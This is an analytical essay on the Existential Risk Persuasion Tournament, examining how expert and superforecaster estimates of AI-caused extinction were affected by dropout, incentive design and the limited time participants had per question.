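# Dropout and limited time per question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

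## How the tournament worked and what it found about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that ran online from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, asked 169 participants how likely it is that artificial intelligence, nuclear war and other dangers will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Roughly half of the participants were specialists in these dangers. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. FRI published the results in July 2023 in a report of nearly 800 pages, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. People usually cite it for its finding that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster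 gave 0.38%.

### Why FRI ran it

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with one of the organisers. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director at FRI, which he runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments first identified the superforecasters. Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and many people were quoting its table of risks to humanity, although the estimates were only Ord's own. COVID-19 had also made people take pandemics seriously, and some claimed to have seen it coming. Karger looked for a systematic survey of expert opinion and found little beyond a quick poll at a conference and some policy papers. Definitions also varied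 so widely that "risk from AI" could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to everyone dying.

An ordinary forecasting tournament was poorly suited to existential risk because it scores forecasts of events a year or two away, and nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to learn from it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this domain and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. So the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) added persuasion to the design and paid people to argue well. In FRI's later follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, the organisers described two aims: to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, and to find out whether accuracy on short-run questions is associated with any particular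 view of the long run.

### Who took part

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's forum posts reverse these figures. For example, Rose Hadshar's post on AI risk, written jointly with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But FRI's full report counts 80 experts, and Hadshar's own table of results lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the total of 80 in her post.

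Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate, and 15 were "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity. The 3% comes only from the AI specialists, because only they count as domain experts on an AI question. A nuclear specialist's view of AI is counted separately.

FRI recruited its experts by writing to research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI wanted the mix of fields to roughly match the number of questions on each topic, so AI specialists outnumber climate specialists. The organisers asked applicants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, which is a lot for a busy researcher, and Karger called the resulting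 group a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the exercise. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The "AI experts" were 32 volunteers, so their median of 3% may be right but doesn't necessarily represent the opinion of the AI field.

### The four stages

In the first stage, each participant had to forecast the main extinction and catastrophe questions, plus a share of several dozen shorter-run ones, alone and before seeing anyone else's numbers. These are the only forecasts that other participants had no chance to influence.

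FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. The expert teams mixed specialisms, so an AI researcher might share a team with a climate scientist. Team members discussed the questions on an online platform, revised their forecasts and could take on more questions. One participant, commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames.

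The two groups first met in the third stage, when FRI merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts and asked everyone to update their forecasts again. Another participant recalled that by then people had been taking part for months and were no longer required to post on the forum, as they had been in the first team stage.

In the fourth stage, each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Participants looked at other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own forecasts one last time.

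At every stage, FRI asked participants for a numerical forecast and a rationale, the written explanation behind it. Participants wrote more than five million words. Because of the order of the stages, a superforecaster could hear an AI expert's case first-hand only in the second half of the tournament, and only from experts who were still taking part.

### What FRI paid for

The organisers promised recruits between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on how much they engaged and how accurate they were. Part of the money rewarded staying in the tournament, and one participant cited this payment for "just keeping at it" as a reason for not quitting.

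For questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030, FRI put money in escrow and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what she believes. A standard example is a quadratic penalty, where a forecaster who states probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If her true belief is *q*, her expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

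That scheme doesn't work for questions about 2100. Few people will work harder today for a bonus due in 78 years, and nobody could be paid after human extinction. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. On each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. FRI scored the two guesses. For example, a participant who believed the probability was 5% might guess 0.5% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

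Some evidence supports the idea. Karger described an experiment in which he and his colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them short-run questions with checkable answers. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. But the experiment covered only short-run questions, and the method depends heavily on whose answers people are asked to predict. Karger noted that a sensible person asked to predict what a random passer-by thinks about a hard question might just say 50%.

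Hadshar lists incentives for accuracy among the things that set the XPT apart from ordinary expert surveys. But Karger said that on the long-run questions, FRI's report mostly uses people's own beliefs, the first of the three numbers, which had no incentive attached. The headline figures of 3% and 0.38% are therefore sincere opinions, like survey answers, though they come from people who had spent far longer on the subject than most survey respondents do.

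FRI also offered prizes for good rationales, and it tried bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts.

### What the two groups said about AI

FRI spent about six months on definitions. "Extinction" in the XPT covers the death of everyone and also any fall in the world's population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. AI has to be the cause in both cases. These are the final medians as Hadshar reports them:

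| Risk from AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of catastrophe by then is between five and six times as high. The ratio is far larger for nearer dates, reaching 200 to 1 for extinction by 2030. That last ratio is not a reliable measure, because the superforecasters' figure of 0.0001% is one in a million and, as Karger said, researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of such small probabilities. When FRI asked the general public to answer extinction questions as odds ("one in so many")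 instead of percentages, the answers fell by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee guessed that the format would affect the tournament's participants less than the public, which is plausible, but FRI had not tested it on them.

The figures 6% and 1%, which also circulate, are the medians for extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, though Karger attributed them to AI at one point in the interview.

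Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about some risks but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. Their estimates for nuclear extinction differed by a factor of about seven, but both were below 1%. The widest gap in percentage points was on AI.

Both groups expected advanced AI this century. The question defined it by a long list of capabilities, and the median forecast for its arrival was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour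 across the board, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts who replied put it at 6%. Without that supposition, the same superforecasters had put it at 0.225% and most of the same experts at 2%. Assuming the technology arrives therefore raised both estimates but left most of the gap between them, which suggests that the disagreement is largely about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond to it.

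### Two findings to keep apart

In the XPT, domain experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, their estimates were 12% and about 2%. The groups did not converge, although the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had expected months of argument to draw their forecasts together. Avital Morris wrote in another post with FRI that participants "disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament" about AI extinction as at the beginning. According to FRI, few people changed their minds on any topic, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

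The two findings need different evidence, though people often quote them together as if the second confirmed the first. To measure a group's level of concern, FRI needed honest and reasonably considered answers from the right people only once. Those estimates would still exist if every expert had dropped out after the first stage. To measure convergence, FRI needed answers from the same people before and after a real exchange of arguments between the two groups. If participants missed that exchange or read little of it, their forecasts can't show that the arguments failed to persuade them.

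The XPT had both attrition and thin engagement, and either problem can occur without the other. Attrition means that participants left before the study ended, as about half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters did. Thin engagement means that participants who stayed gave a particular question little time, reasoning or discussion.

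## Who dropped out, and what that could distort

Of the 169 people who took part in the XPT, 111 completed all four stages: 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. These counts come from a footnote in the version of the study that FRI's researchers published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison by Anthropic's model Claude of that article and the 2023 report, quotes the footnote. So 41 of the 80 experts (51%) and 17 of the 89 superforecasters (19%) dropped out, the same percentages that a commenter cited when FRI announced its results. In total, 58 of the 169 participants dropped out, which matches the "roughly 34%" attrition given in the 2023 report.

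Anyone who didn't complete all four stages counts as a dropout. That includes both people who left after answering the first questions in June, before they met the other group, and people who argued with that group for weeks and missed only the last round in October. The 51% also covers experts of every kind, and the AI specialists may have dropped out at a different rate from the biologists and nuclear analysts.

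Statisticians call a difference like this differential attrition. The gap is 32 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so chance is a poor explanation. The most likely explanation is that the experts who dropped out were too busy for what Morris described as a "demanding multi-month marathon". Superforecasters were used to long tournaments and knew what to expect.

Experts dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters. They made up 47% of the panel at the start but 35% of those who finished, which left almost two superforecasters for every expert. If the AI specialists left at the average rate, about 16 of the original 32 remained to argue for AI risk to 72 superforecasters. A superforecaster who finished the tournament without being persuaded may have heard that argument from only one or two people who worked on AI.

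### Whether the medians include the people who left

The size of any bias in the 3% and 0.38% depends on what FRI did with the forecasts of people who left. It seems to have kept them. Hadshar reports that the final superforecaster median for AI extinction is based on 88 forecasts. Only 72 superforecasters finished, so at least 16 of those forecasts came from people who had dropped out. The expert median is based on forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI specialists. Across both groups, 163 of the 169 participants have a forecast for AI extinction by 2100 in the data FRI released. According to the journal footnote, the paper reports leavers' data "in relevant analyses".

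If a participant quit in July, the final median still includes the last forecast she entered, which she could no longer update.

An invented example shows why it matters whether the organisers keep such forecasts. Suppose ten experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 20 and 30%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth forecasts, at 6%. Now the experts at 2, 7, 10, 20 and 30% leave, and nobody changes their forecast. If the organisers calculate the final median from the five who remain, they get 3%. Concern appears to have halved, but only because four of the five experts above the original median left.

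Dropout can also hide real changes in experts' estimates. Suppose the three least worried of the same ten experts leave, and the other seven each cut their estimate by a quarter after talking to superforecasters. The median of those seven is 6%, the same as the full panel's starting median, so the debate appears to have had no effect even though all seven lowered their estimates.

Keeping the leavers' last forecasts fixes both of these cases but can fail in another. Suppose the experts at 3, 5, 7, 8 and 30% leave before meeting any superforecasters, and the five who stay are so impressed by the superforecasters that they halve their estimates. If all ten had stayed and halved their estimates, the median would have fallen to 3%. With the leavers' first forecasts kept unchanged, it falls only to 5%.

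| Invented case (median at the start: 6%) | Stayers only | Leavers' last forecasts kept | If all ten had stayed and reacted alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leave, nobody revises | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| The three least worried leave, the rest cut by a quarter | 6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Five leave, mostly from the middle, the rest halve | 1% | 5% | 3% |

Because FRI kept the leavers' forecasts, its published medians avoid the first two errors and remain exposed to the third.

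### From the first stage to the last

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. How much closer the groups came depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap fell by a little more than half, from 5.5 to about 2.6. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell less, from 12 to about 8. In doublings, a natural way to compare small probabilities, the gap fell from 3.6 to 3.

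Morris stated that the participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. This is fair on the last of these scales but hard to defend on the first. All of the narrowing in percentage points came from the experts. The superforecasters' median also fell, which alone would have widened the gap slightly.

FRI required everyone to answer the main extinction questions in the first stage, and 29 of the 32 AI specialists are in the final median, so the two medians should cover nearly the same people. If they do, the fall from 6% to 3% can't be due only to worried experts leaving, as in the first invented case, and some experts must have lowered their forecasts.

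A few people changing their forecasts could have halved the median. A median depends only on the forecasts near the middle, and in a small panel those can be far apart. If nobody leaves the invented panel and two of its ten members revise their forecasts, one from 7% to 2% and the other from 8% to 3%, the median drops from 6% to 3%, even though the other eight forecasts stay the same. So a halved median is compatible with FRI's finding that few people changed their minds. It's weak evidence that the experts as a group were persuaded, and equally weak evidence that they were stubborn, since those who left early had no chance to hear the other side.

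### What a smaller panel does to the uncertainty

Even if people leave entirely at random, a smaller panel gives a less certain median. Suppose for a moment that the AI experts were a random draw from some larger population of AI experts. Each of them would then have an even chance of falling above or below that population's true median, like a coin toss. For *n* forecasts, the chance that the true median lies between the *k*th lowest and the *k*th highest is

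1 − 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k* − 1)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. With 29 forecasts, the narrowest such range that reaches 95% runs from the 9th lowest to the 9th highest and leaves out eight people at each end. With 15 forecasts, roughly what would remain if half of the AI experts were gone, it runs from the 4th lowest to the 4th highest and leaves out only three at each end. The range then covers the middle 60% of the panel instead of the middle 45%. When opinions run from a fraction of 1% to 30%, that can add several percentage points.

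FRI avoided most of this loss of precision in its headline medians by including forecasts from people who dropped out. Analyses of only the experts who finished have a wider range of uncertainty. This includes analyses of whether the debate changed minds, because only people still in the tournament could take part in the debate.

FRI also published bootstrapped confidence intervals for its medians. To make one, a researcher draws many new panels at random from the actual forecasts, allowing repeats, and records how much the median varies. The intervals reflect the uncertainty that comes from having a small panel, but they can't correct for bias if the people who dropped out would have forecast differently, because the method uses only the forecasts in the data.

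### Whether the leavers thought differently

The survey FRI ran after the tournament provides a partial test. It drew answers from 78 superforecasters and from 21 of the 29 AI experts whose forecasts make up the extinction median. Some of those superforecasters had not finished the tournament, since only 72 did, but people who skip the closing survey probably have a good deal in common with people who quit.

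Those who answered the survey had given lower forecasts of extinction during the tournament than their groups as a whole. The median was 2% for the AI experts who answered, against 3% for all 29, and 0.225% for the superforecasters who answered, against 0.38% for all 88. At least 15 of the 29 AI experts gave 3% or more, because their median was 3%. At most 10 of the 21 who answered can have done so, because their median was 2%. So at least five of the eight who didn't answer had put the chance of extinction at 3% or higher.

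Judging by the survey, the less committed AI experts were therefore somewhat more worried. Leaving them out would have made the experts seem less worried but barely changed the contrast with the superforecasters. The ratio between the groups is about 9 among those who answered and about 8 in the full panel.

This counts against part of a conjecture that a commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, based on the dropout rates. The commenter argued that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but a strange choice for an expert, and that the 51% of experts who left may have been second-guessing it. The experts who joined anyway would then be unusually open to unorthodox decisions and beliefs, much like people who score high on "openness" in personality tests, and may also be readier to accept that AI could kill everyone. On this view,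 the gap between the groups partly reflects who was willing to take part.

The conjecture covers both who joined and who stayed, but the dropout figures are evidence only about who stayed. If open-minded experts were more likely to stay, and openness raises estimates of AI risk, then the experts who stayed should have been more worried than those who left. The survey suggests the opposite, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 29 people and an imperfect stand-in for dropout. The part about joining may well be right, but testing it would require personality scores for both the participants and the experts who turned the tournament down.

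People also left for reasons that had little to do with how worried they were. One participant, neither an academic nor a superforecaster, found the tournament through a blog and later described leaving it. The participant put a lot of thought into the first round of forecasts, did a little of the second stage, and lost interest when nobody on the team, the participant included, got a discussion going. An organiser quickly agreed to the participant's request to withdraw. The participant was sceptical of existential risk in general and found it tedious to reword the same scepticism for each question. To the participant, the questions seemed to push people towards taking the risks seriously, "a bit like a push poll".

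This participant was relatively unworried, whereas the survey suggests that the AI specialists who dropped out were more worried. One case can't show which group was more common among those who left, but it does show that someone could do careful work in the first stage and leave before the experts and superforecasters met. The participant didn't know whether FRI had used their forecasts from that stage.

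### Karger's reply

Ezra Karger answered the criticism in the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He said attrition was "a big problem" for measuring how beliefs changed between the early and late parts of the tournament. Many more experts than superforecasters left, so the results might understate how much a full panel would have updated. He was much less worried about the overall numbers, because participants had given independent forecasts, those who stayed didn't change their minds much, and those who left probably wouldn't have either. He concluded that the final forecasts are very close to what FRI would have got without attrition.

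The first premise, that the forecasts were independent, holds for the first stage by design. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because FRI already had the leavers' own answers about how worried they were, whatever they would have done later.

Karger's second premise concerns people whom the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could observe to the end, and FRI's analysis supports it. FRI found little change even among its most active participants, the group least affected by dropout. The halving of the AI experts' median counts somewhat against the premise but doesn't refute it, since a few revised forecasts near the median would be enough to cause it. The participants who stayed may also have been making less effort by then, but that problem would remain even if nobody had left.

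Karger's claim about the people who left is the weak one, because it is his opinion and not something anyone observed. It is also in tension with his concession that attrition was a big problem for measuring belief change, since attrition can hide updating only if some of the people who left would have updated. The stubbornness of those who stayed doesn't show that those who left were stubborn too, because whether the two groups were alike is what's in dispute. An expert who left because of a grant deadline may have been as persuadable as anyone, while one who left because the discussion seemed pointless may have been less so.

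Researchers could check some of this with *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) public release of the tournament's data and code, which includes anonymous user IDs, each expert's specialty and the stage of each forecast. They could identify the AI specialists whose forecasts stop early, compare their first answers with those of the specialists who continued, and see whether those who left had begun to revise their answers before leaving. A large difference in first answers would be a reason to distrust any analysis based only on finishers. But even identical first answers wouldn't show how those who left would have responded to the superforecasters' arguments. To find that out, FRI would have to contact them, show them the arguments they missed and ask for new forecasts.

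Outside reviewers have also asked about attrition. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024 and a second evaluation three days later. According to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the 2023 report and the 2025 journal article that The Unjournal requested, the summary of the evaluations includes the question of whether the authors "adequately consider the potential for attrition bias". *Deep Analysis* concludes that the article added no formal analysis of attrition and discussed it less than the report had, perhaps because journals allow less space.

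For a later study of nuclear risk, Karger said, FRI planned to survey 100 experts, and perhaps survey them again later, instead of asking them to spend four months together on an online platform. Far more of them should finish. Without the months of argument between groups, though, such a study can measure how worried experts are but can't test whether superforecasters could persuade them to worry less.

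## How many questions there were, and how much thought each received

Even participants who finished the XPT could spend very little time on AI, because AI extinction was one question among dozens. Published counts of the questions vary widely. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, gave a count of 59 in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023). The 2023 report mentions "45 shorter-run indicators", according to a passage a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In 2025 the institute gave a total of 172, of which 38 had known outcomes by then.

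The first two figures fit together if the remaining 14 questions are the core ones about extinction and catastrophe. The 172 probably counts each deadline separately. AI extinction is a single question, number 4, on McCluskey's list, but participants gave separate probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100. At about three deadlines each, 59 questions come to roughly 172. FRI's numbering also suggests this. In the article that gives the total as 172, question 51 is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. That number is close to the 45 and 46 that McCluskey cites for two other AI questions. FRI doesn't explain the count there, so this is an inference.

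The more useful number for judging the workload is 59, because someone who has thought hard about AI extinction by 2100 has already done some of the thinking for 2050. But it understates how many answers a participant might have to enter. The AI extinction question alone could require up to nine, because it had three deadlines and participants could be asked to give their own forecast for each and to guess the superforecasters' and the experts'.

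### What participants had to answer

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI gave each participant a random subset of questions in addition to the compulsory core questions, and that most people left some questions blank. McCluskey says the organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 assigned questions during the persuasion stages and encouraged them to look at more. It is unclear from his wording whether the 15 include the core questions. If they don't, the minimum was close to 30.

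McCluskey also gives the number of people who answered two of the AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Other experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction (required) | 88 | 27 | 44 | 159 |
| Most computing power used in an AI experiment (optional for most) | 33 | 2 | 5 | 40 |

His count of AI experts on the extinction question is two below Hadshar's, which makes no difference here. The gap in the second row is striking because the tournament began with almost as many experts as superforecasters, so random assignment should have sent this question to similar numbers of each. Dropout explains part of the gap, but the 33 superforecasters equal 46% of those who finished, and the 7 experts only 18%. The experts seem to have done much less of the optional work even when they stayed, and only two of the 32 AI specialists answered a question squarely in their own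 field. McCluskey guessed that being outnumbered like this put "mild peer pressure" on the specialists' side of an argument.

Numbers this small also make the optional questions nearly useless for measuring convergence, so any serious evidence about it has to come from the core questions. McCluskey reports that the AI experts' median for the cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the tournament, which brought the groups closer together than on most other AI questions. If only two specialists answered this question, as with the one on computing power, one person correcting one estimate could have caused the entire fall, because the median of two forecasts is their average.

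### The time available

FRI asked participants for three hours a week, which adds up to between 36 and 48 hours. A participant who spent 40 hours would have had about 41 minutes per question to answer 59 questions, 1 hour 23 minutes to answer 29, or 2 hours 40 minutes to answer 15. That time had to cover the background reading, the forecast, the written rationale, the discussion and the updates in later stages.

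One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, cited an old note that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. At that speed, first forecasts on 15 questions would take more than half of the 40 hours, and all 59 would take about 88 hours.

Reading other people's work was a bigger problem than writing. The five million words FRI collected average about 30,000 per participant, or 500 for each of 59 questions. At that rate, a team of twelve would write about 355,000 words, which would take 24 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Once FRI merged that team with another of the same size, reading everything would take 47 hours, more than the total time participants were assumed to have. Participants who worked the hours FRI asked for therefore had to skip much of what the other team had written.

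These are averages, and participants surely divided their attention unevenly. They probably spent more time on each core question than on the others, because everyone had to answer the core questions. One participant recalled having little attention left for the rest. If half of the 40 hours went on the 14 core questions, each received almost an hour and a half. The same participant spent hours on research early in the tournament, then lost enthusiasm, procrastinated and took less part in the discussion than planned. If that was common, participants may have given AI extinction decent thought on their own in June but much less in the autumn, when experts and superforecasters were supposed to be persuading each other. The fading effort would then have damaged the test of persuasion far more than the first-stage forecasts.

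### McCluskey's critique

McCluskey thought the first round of persuasion was probably "moderately productive". But the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and he thought there was little left to gain from discussion after a couple of weeks. Towards the end, teams spent a fair amount of time writing summaries and reading other teams' summaries, which he found rarely contained anything important that his own team had missed. Participants also had to go through many pages on the website to find new comments, and they often entered things in the wrong order, so others couldn't see their forecasts.

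McCluskey's main complaint was that 59 questions spread the persuasion too thinly. He would have ignored most of them and concentrated on the few disagreements that drive people's estimates of AI risk, such as when an AGI that doesn't share human goals would become dangerous, and how suddenly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had disappointed before. He never found a way to get them to look closely at why he disagreed.

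McCluskey had one clear success, with a forecaster who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of causal reasoning, and the forecaster came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this forecaster had other similar objections that never came up.

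He was right. The forecaster later listed twelve steps on the sceptics' path from today's AI to human extinction, including advances in robotics, public acceptance, and governments giving up control. As a rough illustration, he suggested that the sceptics give each step a 70% chance and the other camp gives it 90%. Multiplying the twelve steps together gives 1.4% for the sceptics and 28% for the other camp. If McCluskey had completely won the argument about one step and moved a sceptic from 70% to 90% on it, the sceptic's total would have risen only from 1.4% to 1.8%. People who reason this way have to settle most of the steps before their forecasts come noticeably closer, which is unlikely in a debate spread over 59 questions.

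A participant from the opposite camp broadly agreed with McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most superforecasters and might have been tempted to blame the format if his arguments failed. This participant found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning. The participant also thought the platform worked well enough for differences of degree but badly for the fundamental disagreements over AI.

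An expert who commented on McCluskey's post had more success, convincing quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk, though the overall change was modest. Some had not thought of the considerations the expert raised. Others had misread the questions, which suggests they had not engaged with them closely.

### What other participants saw

One participant estimated that only about a third of their team took part in the discussion. On another team, participation fell sharply after the first round. About a fifth of the members kept talking, and many questions had only two or three answers. The participant who withdrew had been on a team where nobody started a discussion.

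Some of the forecasts were incoherent. One participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Somebody estimated that fewer than 100 humans will ever live in the future. Answers like these have a limited effect on a median of 88 forecasts, because even five absurdly low ones move it by only two or three places in the ranking. The same shift matters more among the 29 AI experts.

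Several people blamed the format. The participant who took 90 minutes over one forecast said in the same comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that teammates' feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then the participant had forgotten the reasoning and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes were hard to read because they were often written in a hurry. The participant suggested teams of three to five, with experts working only on questions in their own field. Another participant had enjoyed many conversations in which both sides changed their minds, but perhaps never in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls. This participant accepted that calls would have been harder to organise and much harder for FRI to analyse.

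One participant recalled that posting was no longer required after the merger. They thought fading effort and weaker incentives had contributed to the lack of convergence, but later added that other causes were stronger. Experts may be biased towards overrating the risk and superforecasters towards underrating it, and team loyalty may have made both groups more stubborn.

Not everyone remembers a decline. One participant thought that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Another described a team where several people wrote detailed, well-supported rationales and most of the others made an acceptable effort. That team discussed AI a good deal, but few people changed their minds. There was also little persuasion after the merger, partly because the superforecasters had already raised many of the relevant theories about extinction, including those about AI. More reading time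 might have changed very little on a team like that.

All of these accounts come from roughly fifteen of the 169 participants, who chose to write about the tournament online, mostly on sites whose readers follow AI risk closely. People with a complaint are more likely to write such accounts. With about a dozen people to a team, there would have been around fourteen teams at the start, so a few bad teams could account for most of the complaints. This makes the accounts poor evidence of how common thin engagement was, though they are good evidence that it happened.

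### Copying other people's numbers

A biology expert recalled going along with everyone else's forecasts on AI because they had little to contribute. Another participant thought that about one in eight members of their group had taken a published estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith broke the risk from AI into a chain of steps and multiplied their probabilities, much as the sceptical forecaster did, and got about 5%.

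A biologist who knows little about AI will usually forecast better by copying a specialist than by guessing. Copying works when the people being copied know more and have reached their answers independently. The biology expert, however, copied "everyone else", most of whom were not AI specialists and some of whom may have been copying too. If ten people forecast 2% and six of them took the number from the other four, only four of the ten forecasts are separate opinions.

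FRI's way of grouping participants limits the harm, because a biologist's forecast on AI isn't counted in the 3%. The people who adapted Carlsmith's model had also given the question some thought, since they had to choose a probability for every step. McCluskey worried more about the scoring. He argued that rewarding people for matching other participants' forecasts encourages groupthink and may discourage them from using evidence that is hard to put into words. But he also thought the incentives were weak enough that participants' wish to be accurate might have outweighed them.

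Published estimates could influence even the first-stage forecasts through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others had treated Carlsmith's figure and Toby Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic answers a reasonable person could give.

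The AI experts' first median of 6% is close to the earlier estimates on the list, which could be due to anchoring or to those estimates coming from similar people with similar views. The superforecasters had the same material and started at 0.5%, a tenth of the most common figure on the list, so the list alone can't have determined anyone's answer. To measure its effect, FRI would have had to give randomly chosen participants a different list, or none.

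### Karger's replies

When Rodriguez and Harris raised the complaint about low engagement, Karger called it a great criticism of any research that asks busy experts for their opinions. He replied that no other study of these topics had obtained as much engagement from experts and superforecasters, and that critics of any study can always say people should have spent longer on it.

His first answer is probably right. Even 41 minutes is a long time to spend on one question compared with an ordinary survey, which supports reading the 3% and 0.38% as considered opinions. It is less useful for interpreting the failure to converge, because participants could have done more than the respondents in any earlier study and still have read little of the other side's case.

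The second answer is true in general, but the critics of the XPT objected specifically to the number of questions and the loose requirements after the merger, both of which FRI had chosen.

Karger, who had followed the conversations as an administrator, found some incredibly good, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say what share were of each kind. The XPT didn't require each side to show that it fully grasped an argument before rebutting it, but Morris said FRI was developing this requirement as a remedy for later debates.

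Karger largely agreed with McCluskey about the number of questions. He said he was coming round to the view that FRI should have asked fewer, and that keeping people to one topic or a smaller set would have improved engagement and discussion. Cutting questions would have had a drawback, since FRI needs the short-run ones to find out who forecasts accurately. But many of them did little to explain the dispute about AI. Morris reported that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to predict. Even on the short-run question McCluskey considered most promising, the cost of the largest AI experiment, the sceptics forecast $100 million for 2030 and the people most concerned about AI forecast only $156 million.

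## Whether more time would have changed the AI estimates

Limited engagement matters for the AI estimates only if more thought would have changed participants' answers. The blogger Scott Alexander raised that possibility in a July 2023 article, which Prophet (2023) released as the podcast *The Extinction Tournament*. Alexander suspected that many participants had never before encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, perhaps including some "AI experts" who just build robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, "probably isn't enough for even a smart person" to absorb the subject.

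Alexander's explanation works only if participants were new to the subject, lacked the time to learn it, and would have worried more once they had learned it. He seems to assume the last condition, though people who study an argument for longer sometimes find more flaws in it.

Many of the experts were not beginners. In FRI's survey, 44% of them said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Alexander's description therefore suits the superforecasters better, and their low forecast is the one that needs explaining. It may fit a few experts too. One participant, a software engineer who had worked with machine learning for years, assumed that FRI had counted them as an expert and didn't see why. This participant initially put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. They were then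 shocked by ChatGPT's abilities, but lowered their estimate to between 2% and 2.5% because they took language models as evidence that a capable AI need not have dangerous goals of its own.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, eleven times the AI experts' median, so he had a motive to look for faults in the tournament. He admitted his discomfort and asked whether anyone may disagree with a well-run poll of top experts and the best forecasters. As a compromise, he considered acting on the group's figure, as a good citizen, while keeping his own estimate unchanged so that other people wouldn't count the group's opinion twice. He found it hard to defer to forecasters whose arguments he had already dismissed when other people made them.

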